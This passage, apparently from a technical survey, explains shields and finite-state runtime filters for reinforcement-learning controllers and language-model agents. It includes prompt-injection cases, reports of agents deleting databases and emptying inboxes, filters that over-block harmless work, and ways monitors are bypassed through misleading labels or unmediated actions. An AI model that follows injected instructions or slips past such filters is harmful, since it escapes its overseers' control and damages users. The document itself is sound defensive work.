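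The filter could reject this combination and have the shield compute another, but the next one might be impossible too, and the number of attempts within a step has no fixed limit. Wu and colleagues therefore add two automata to the safety game before installation. The relaxation automaton describes combinations that can't occur in the controller's inputs and outputs, so the shield needn't handle them. The feasibility automaton describes combinations that the shield must never emit. Any winning strategy then produces only combinations that at least one number satisfies.

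At run time, the filter converts the numbers into on/off signals, runs the shield, and uses a linear programming solver to turn the corrected signals back into numbers. There may be infinitely many solutions. If the constraint is |μ| < 0.2, for example, both −0.19 and 0 are legal, but a sudden jump to either could upset the engine, so a second criterion favours smooth signals. To save time, the filter first predicts the current value from recent ones. If the prediction is legal, the filter outputs it without running the solver. Wu and colleagues tested the filter on seven kinds of system, including cruise control and blood glucose control, and report that it produced corrections quickly in all of them. A controller with hard deadlines would also need a worst-case bound on the solver's running time.

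*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, whose filters can return the safe value closest to the proposal, starts from a logic that allows such comparisons inside temporal formulas. Its running example has a whole-number input x, a whole-number output y and two rules:

G((x < 10) → X(y > 9))

G((x ≥ 10) → (y ≤ x)).

The controller breaks them in the last step of this run:

| Step | Input x | Proposed y | What the rules require of y | Emitted y |
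|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | at most 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | at most 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | nothing | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | more than 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | more than 9 and at most 10 | 10 |

There are infinitely many inputs, but they differ only in which combinations of "y > 9" and "y ≤ x" they leave open to the system. The compiler works out these classes:

| Input | y > 9 and y ≤ x | y > 9 and y > x | y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x | y ≤ 9 and y > x |
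|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 8 | impossible | possible | possible | possible |
| x = 9 | impossible | possible | possible | impossible |
| x ≥ 10 | possible | possible | possible | impossible |

In the resulting game, the environment picks one of three input classes and the system picks one of the possible combinations. A standard tool can solve this game. At run time, the filter determines the class of the input and checks the combination that the proposal produces. If it must correct the proposal, it calls an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying constraints on numbers and other data.

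The paper describes two versions of the filter. The first contains a complete controller and corrects any proposal whose combination differs from that controller's, even if the proposal is safe. The second uses the winning region to accept every safe combination, so it interferes less.

To find the classes, the compiler has to decide whether statements of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …" are true. It can do this for linear arithmetic over whole or real numbers, but not for whole-number arithmetic with unrestricted multiplication, where no algorithm can decide all such statements. Each comparison also refers to values from a single step, so a rule that compares two steps, such as one that lets the speed rise by at most 2 per step, can't be written directly. Stored data caused the same difficulty for process-algebraic filters, because remembering an arbitrary number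 takes infinitely many states.

### Computing the shield during operation

A shield computed in advance has an answer for every state, although the system will visit only a few of them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the answers during operation for the states just ahead. They use a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake moves through corridors and can turn only at crossings. The time it takes to cross a corridor is available for computation:

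1. When the snake enters a corridor, the program works out every position the opponent could reach by the time the snake arrives at the next crossing.
2. It extends this model by a fixed horizon of further steps.
3. For each exit from the crossing, a model checker computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the horizon.
4. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the exits that are too risky. If none is safe enough, it permits the safest.

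If the opponent makes a decision in the meantime, the program can update the results, because some of the possible futures have dropped out.

With a horizon of up to 17 steps, each of the 200 computations measured took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was under a second, but the slowest took about three. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes, since the time grows exponentially with the horizon. The length of the snakes made little difference to the time, although the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with their length. Computing an offline shield for a similar game took about six hours with a horizon of only ten steps.

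The method no longer gives an absolute guarantee. The shield can't detect a danger just beyond its horizon, so the snake may enter a position where every exit is risky. The risks also depend on a probabilistic model of the opponent. Because the computation time has no upper limit, the method only suits agents that can wait for a late answer, which a service robot at the end of a corridor usually can but a car on a motorway can't.

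The experiments also show how much an agent can come to depend on its shield. An agent trained with a shield won 906 of 1,000 games when it had a shield and 698 when it didn't. An agent trained without a shield won 913 and 870. Penalising blocked actions while training with a shield raised the number of wins without one to 776 at most.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the overhead of running a shield at every step. Before deployment, a verification tool divides the possible inputs of a trained neural network into regions where the network's outputs are provably safe and regions where they may not be. The shield then runs only in the regions not proven safe. The paper reports a drastic reduction in overhead, with safety still guaranteed for all inputs. However, the method gives up one of the main advantages of a shield, that it works for any controller,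 because the regions are specific to one network. Further training makes them invalid, and the verification tool must be able to analyse the network.

### Splitting a shield among several agents

Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint states. Five drones on a grid of 100 cells have 10¹⁰ joint positions. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that central shields have failed in practice with as few as two agents. Even when a central shield is small enough to compute, every agent must communicate with it at every step.

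*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the shield by area, so that each factored shield monitors the agents in its own part of the state space. An agent must request to cross a border, and the shields on both sides have to allow it. The number of shields therefore depends on the area and not on the number of agents. But neighbouring shields don't share information about what lies across the border, so they may reject harmless crossings and leave agents stuck, as the 2023 paper points out. The dynamic shields in that paper follow the agents instead of covering fixed areas. As *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) explains, they merge when agents come close, which keeps communication low while the agents are apart. When many agents gather in one place, however, the merged shield again has to consider all their joint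 states.

Each agent can instead have its own shield. Suppose two drones reach a narrow gap, and each can go or wait. A central shield forbids only the joint action where both go. If each local shield permits every action that occurs in some safe joint action, both drones can go and collide. Without communication, the local shields guarantee safety only if every combination of the actions they permit is safe. They can then let one drone go or wait, but they must make the other wait. This excludes a safe joint action, where the drone that has to wait goes and the other waits.

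*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method that builds such local shields automatically. It starts from one safe joint action in each situation and adds actions for each agent as long as every combination remains safe. The result is generally stricter than the central shield. The 2026 paper's own method instead certifies several divisions of responsibility, called contracts, in advance and lets the agents learn which to use. At the gap, one contract would let A go first and another would let B go first, so the drones could learn to choose the one that favors the more urgent delivery. Both drones would still have to follow the same contract at the same time, because the collision would recur if each followed the contract that let it go first.

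## Can such filters restrain agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model acts through tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading email, transferring money or running a program. At each step, the model writes a tool call, and a surrounding program called the harness executes it and returns the result as text. The model may misread a result, drift from its task, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page (a prompt injection). Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sapien* that agents have already emptied their users' inboxes and deleted production databases.

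A filter in the harness can treat the language model as a black box, as it would any other controller. A labelling function maps each tool call to a symbol, and a finite-state machine reads the symbol and permits the call, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. Blocking is easier here than at a road crossing because the machine has the option of outputting no action. The harness then does not run the call and returns an error message to the model.

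### One run of the request-approval machine

The two-state machine for requests and approvals fits this setting if q means that the agent reads text from outside, p that it sends an email, and r that the user approves. The agent may then send email freely until it reads outside text, which could contain hidden instructions. After that, it needs approval.

| Step | Event | Symbol | Stored b | Response | Next b |
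|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent emails Alice | p | 0 | permit | 0 |
| 2 | Agent reads a web page | q | 0 | permit | 1 |
| 3 | Agent tries to email Bob | p | 1 | block and ask the user | 1 |
| 4 | User approves | r | 1 | none | 0 |
| 5 | Agent emails Bob | p | 0 | permit | 0 |
| 6 | Agent emails Carol | p | 0 | permit | 0 |

Step 6 is probably a mistake, because the user approved an email to Bob, not Carol. To tie the approval to a recipient, the filter has to store an address, and the number of possible addresses is unlimited. Recent systems therefore use a finite machine for the order of calls and store data alongside it.

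If the labels are correct, an agent that has read outside text can't send email until it receives approval, whatever the language model proposes. Rules that each examine a single call can't guarantee this, and a second language model that judges the calls can't guarantee anything. Many published systems combine these designs, so what they can guarantee depends on which part decides whether a call is allowed.

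### Rules about single events

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) proposed temporal-logic constraints for robots driven by language models. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler rule language, in which each rule consists of a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a bank transfer, and the recipient isn't a family member, the user has to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or make the language model reconsider.

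AgentSpec is a set of rules, not an automaton, and most of the published examples check only the current action or situation. The rules' conditions are Python functions that can read the whole run so far, so a programmer can hand-write rules that depend on history. But AgentSpec doesn't check whether the rules together leave the agent a legal way to continue.

The group tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky test cases, and reports that it intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs. The group's figures for the 25 risk categories add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's programs didn't contain the relevant flaw. The group inspected the flagged programs and found 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

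In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, but the robot also completed fewer safe tasks (54.3%, down from 58.6%). Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run. The group wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that such rules can cover known hazards, but not whether they can handle new ones. In a third test, AgentSpec prevented all eight traffic violations, but the driving software contained no language model.

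### Learned judges and predictors

*ShieldAgent* (2025) organises its rules as circuits of logical predicates. A language model plans how to check whether each predicate is true, using similar past cases as examples. The rules are explicit, but their inputs come from a learned model, so the verdict can be wrong even if the rules are right.

ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), previously called Pro2Guard, predicts danger from the agent's past behaviour. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then counts how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another in recorded runs, and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a finite-state model with a probability for each transition. When the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops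 the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

ProbGuard has finitely many states, but it isn't a shield in the sense used so far. Unlike a probabilistic shield, it computes the risk for an agent that continues to behave as it did in the recorded runs, so a new language model or prompt can make the estimates wrong. The language model may also ignore the warning. These are some results for household tasks with GPT-4o mini:

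| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also kept most tasks from being finished. Warnings were a better compromise between safety and task completion. In tests with driving software, ProbGuard raised false alarms in none of the safe runs at θ = 0.3, in 75% at 0.5, and in all of them at 0.7. With risks computed in advance, a decision for a household agent took less than 50 milliseconds.

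### Finite-state filters for tool calls

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule similar to the request-approval machine, forbidding risky actions without earlier approval. They wrote it in temporal logic for five kinds of action, such as deleting data, moving money and sending files. They ran a monitor on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a collection of everyday office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. For the banking tasks alone, it flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

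The recordings contain no approvals, so the monitor never reached a state in which a risky action was allowed. A list of forbidden verbs would have given the same verdicts. In live use, each alarm could prompt the user for confirmation instead of causing the task to fail, but users who have to confirm most ordinary bank transfers will probably stop reading the prompts.

Before the agent starts, Sapien uses a language model to translate the user's request into a regular expression over tool calls, so the rules are specific to the task. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, and then permits a payment only to Acme and only for an amount in the list. Sapien compiles the expression into a nondeterministic automaton and tracks every state the automaton could be in, along with the data stored in reaching that state. This is the subset construction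 with data attached, so Sapien is a finite-state filter with respect to the order of calls.

Tiffany and colleagues didn't count how often an attack fooled a particular agent. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and determined whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is the right test for a filter, because its guarantee must not depend on the controller. They compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task, on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks:

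| | AgentDojo, four models | Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 949 | 212 |
| Blocked by a list of permitted tools | 83–87% | 32% |
| Blocked by Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |
| Loss of completed tasks with Sapien | 1 to 5 of 97 | up to 4% |
| Average time per task without a filter | 12–62 s | 548 s |
| Average time per task with Sapien | 66–144 s | 679 s |

Each deterministic check takes less than a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from writing the policy, which took 148 seconds on average for a Toolathlon task. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocks within one retry. But on AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 blocked calls led to a permitted one, often because the policy had wrongly blocked the action that the task required.

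*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter closest to the shields of the earlier sections. The filter enforces a company's procedures, such as a travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometres. A language model translates the manual into LTL formulas and constraints on call arguments. A compiler turns the formulas into a game in which the agent picks a call and the environment picks its result. For each state of the game, the compiler marks which calls are unsafe and which bring the agent closer to finishing its duties. The filter tracks each route separately, so a distance check for one trip doesn't permit a booking for another.

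MENTOR can act as a post-shield that blocks an unsafe tool call and suggests a legal one. If it has access to the language model's next-token probabilities, it can also work like a pre-shield by setting to zero the probability of any token that can lead only to the names of unsafe tools. This doesn't rule out every unsafe combination of arguments, so MENTOR still checks the finished call.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec and two other guards, Progent and DynaGuard. Progent checks each call's own arguments against rules that a language model may rewrite during the run. DynaGuard is a language model trained to judge calls. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table gives the percentage of single runs that completed the task in line with the manual.

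| Guard | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline | Seconds per call, Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 48 | 31 | 46 | 10.0 |
| AgentSpec | 71 | 54 | 47 | 51 | 10.0 |
| Progent | 66 | 45 | 33 | 45 | 44.3 |
| DynaGuard | 34 | 47 | 31 | 37 | 13.3 |
| MENTOR, advice in text | 80 | 78 | 53 | 75 | 9.6 |
| MENTOR, tokens masked | 70 | 68 | 57 | 70 | 10.5 |

DynaGuard, the learned judge, did worst. In one airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misapplied a rule about asking the user for confirmation. AgentSpec blocked some calls correctly but didn't suggest an alternative, so the agent often got stuck. Much of MENTOR's lead may therefore come from its advice rather than better detection of violations.

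The group evaluated its own system on its own tasks, and the system didn't lead in every case. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, AgentSpec scored 84% in Operations and MENTOR at most 79%. Masking tokens also slows down fast models. For Llama 3.1 in Operations, it raised the time per call from 0.6 to 2.3 seconds.

*VIGIL* (2026) enforces rules about order and history with an SMT solver instead of an automaton. For each decision, it translates the policy and the run so far into one query for the solver. Its rules have the same exact meaning as an automaton's, but each query has to cover the recorded history instead of a stored state.

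### One effect, many routes

Only one signal turns a light green at a road crossing, but an agent can delete a file with a file tool, a shell command or a program it has just written. The labelling function must give all three the same symbol, or the filter will enforce its rule on only some of them. Tiffany and colleagues note that checking the arguments isn't enough for a tool that runs arbitrary Python code, because the filter would have to analyse the program.

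The best response is to list the actions the agent may take, rather than those it may not. Any route the designer overlooked is then blocked, so the oversight prevents some work but doesn't compromise safety. This requires narrow tools. A payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount is easy to check, because its arguments determine its effect. In the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues denied all agents the tool for running Python and required Sapien's policies to specify which terminal commands were acceptable. These restrictions affected only a handful of tasks, but an agent that writes and tests software can't work without general tools.

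The designer can also filter at a lower level, where the operating system opens files and network connections. Every program has to pass through this level, so the filter has far fewer routes to cover. But the symbols carry less information. A filter there can block all writes outside one folder, but it can't check whether an email matches what the user asked for.

Even with narrow tools, a permitted call can do harm through its content. In one Toolathlon task, the agent has to summarise interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a recommendation to hire. The accurate summary and the false one require the same call to the same file. Attacks that depended on meaning in this way made up 82% of those that Sapien didn't block on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon.

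### Planning without an environment model

The water-tank shield could act in time because its designer knew how fast the water could rise. The designer of a filter for a language-model agent rarely has a comparable model of the internet, a company's computers or the people who answer the agent's emails.

For many rules, the filter doesn't need to plan ahead. If a rule only forbids certain calls, as the request-approval rule does, blocking a call never violates it.

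Restraining an agent is harder when doing nothing can also break a rule. In an example from the ProbGuard paper, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the agent is already outside, blocking its next action doesn't turn off the stove. The filter has to send the agent back before the ten minutes are up, which requires knowing how long the return takes.

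ProbGuard fills this gap with a model learned from data, but its developers recorded only 30 runs for each household task. They calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even with that many runs, the estimates would have no guarantee if the chosen facts leave out something that affects what happens next.

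MENTOR plans over the order of calls instead, and leaves the result of each one to the environment. This keeps an agent from finishing before it has made the required booking. But if every booking attempt fails, no filter can make one succeed, so only MENTOR's rules about forbidden calls can hold without exception. In the tests with the four sets of tasks above, MENTOR stopped enforcing unfinished duties after 25 calls so that the agent could end its run.

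Another approach is to check the agent's plan before the agent starts. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, which translates the plan into a finite transition system and checks it against temporal rules. This can reveal a conflict several steps ahead, but only if the agent can foresee its steps. An agent that has to read an email to find out what to do next can't plan the rest in detail.

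### Rules and labels from a language model

Companies write their procedures in ordinary language, and few people can translate them reliably into temporal logic. Most recent systems therefore use a language model to translate them. The finite-state machine then enforces the resulting rules exactly, including any mistakes in them.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for AgentSpec. These rules caught 87% of risky programs in new test cases, but prevented only five of the eight traffic violations. Some rules were too narrow and protected the particular system files in the examples but not similar ones. Others were too broad. One rule, meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids, banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

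MENTOR checks its translation by having one language model write the formulas while another writes example runs and labels them as compliant or not. A program compares the two, and the models revise their work until they agree or reach a limit. The agent's performance still depends on which model writes the rules. A Qwen3-8B agent succeeded in all three runs on 64% of the Operations tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on only 34% with rules from some weaker models. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the models doesn't prove the rules correct, since both may misread the manual in the same way.

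The best defence of this approach is that the translation happens before the agent reads anything an attacker has written. Sapien's policy writer reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a prompt injection can mislead the agent but can't change the policy. However, for a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien has to read the list before it can write the rest of the policy, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the rules. When the rules come from a manual, a company can also have people review them once and then use them for thousands of tasks, but Sapien writes a new policy for every request, so people are unlikely to review each one.

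Labels are harder to protect, because the filter needs them during the run and often has to derive them from text that an attacker could have written. If that text misleads the filter, the trace may satisfy every rule even though the agent's real behaviour doesn't. Labels can also be wrong without any attacker. Kekatos and colleagues first identified approvals by keywords, including "ack", which matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of attacks detected from 61.6% to 70.1%.

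Poor labels can make an agent less useful than it would be without a filter. In the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, Anand and colleagues tried several language models as labellers for MENTOR, again with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| Labeller | Tasks completed correctly in three runs out of three |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% |
| Five open models without this training | 2–7% |

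Without a shield, the same agent completed a third of these tasks correctly in all five runs, a stricter standard. A small labeller can therefore work well, but the designer has to test it on the kind of text it will read.

The designer can also limit the harm from a wrong label by using labels only to add restrictions, never to lift them. In Sapien, a policy may ask a language model whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but only as an extra condition on a call that already satisfies the other rules. If an attacker gets the model to approve an unfaithful summary, the email may contain false statements, but it still goes only to the recipient named in the policy.

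### Actions that bypass the filter

A filter governs only the actions that pass through it, so every action must pass through it. Computer scientists call this requirement complete mediation. It goes back to James Anderson's 1972 description of a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a protected resource, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. A Mealy machine with a few states is easily small enough. Whether it checks every access and resists tampering depends on the system around it, and Tiffany and colleagues explicitly assume that every tool call passes through Sapien and that nothing can bypass it.

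Some of an agent's effects don't pass through tool calls, so a filter on those calls can't check them. The agent's final answer goes straight to the user, who may act on it. One attack goal in AgentDojo only requires the agent to output a certain sentence, and it accounts for 36% of the attacks that succeeded against Sapien there. Anand and colleagues also leave conversations with people outside MENTOR's scope. A program that the agent starts through a permitted call may also keep acting without further tool calls.

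The best defense is to make the filter the only way to reach anything valuable. If only the harness has the password to an account on the mail server, an agent that bypasses the harness can't use that account. The filter should also run where the agent can't modify it, much as Lanotte and colleagues put their filters for industrial controllers on separate hardware. Someone has to check these ordinary security measures for each installation, because the proof that a filter enforces its rule covers only the actions that reach the filter.
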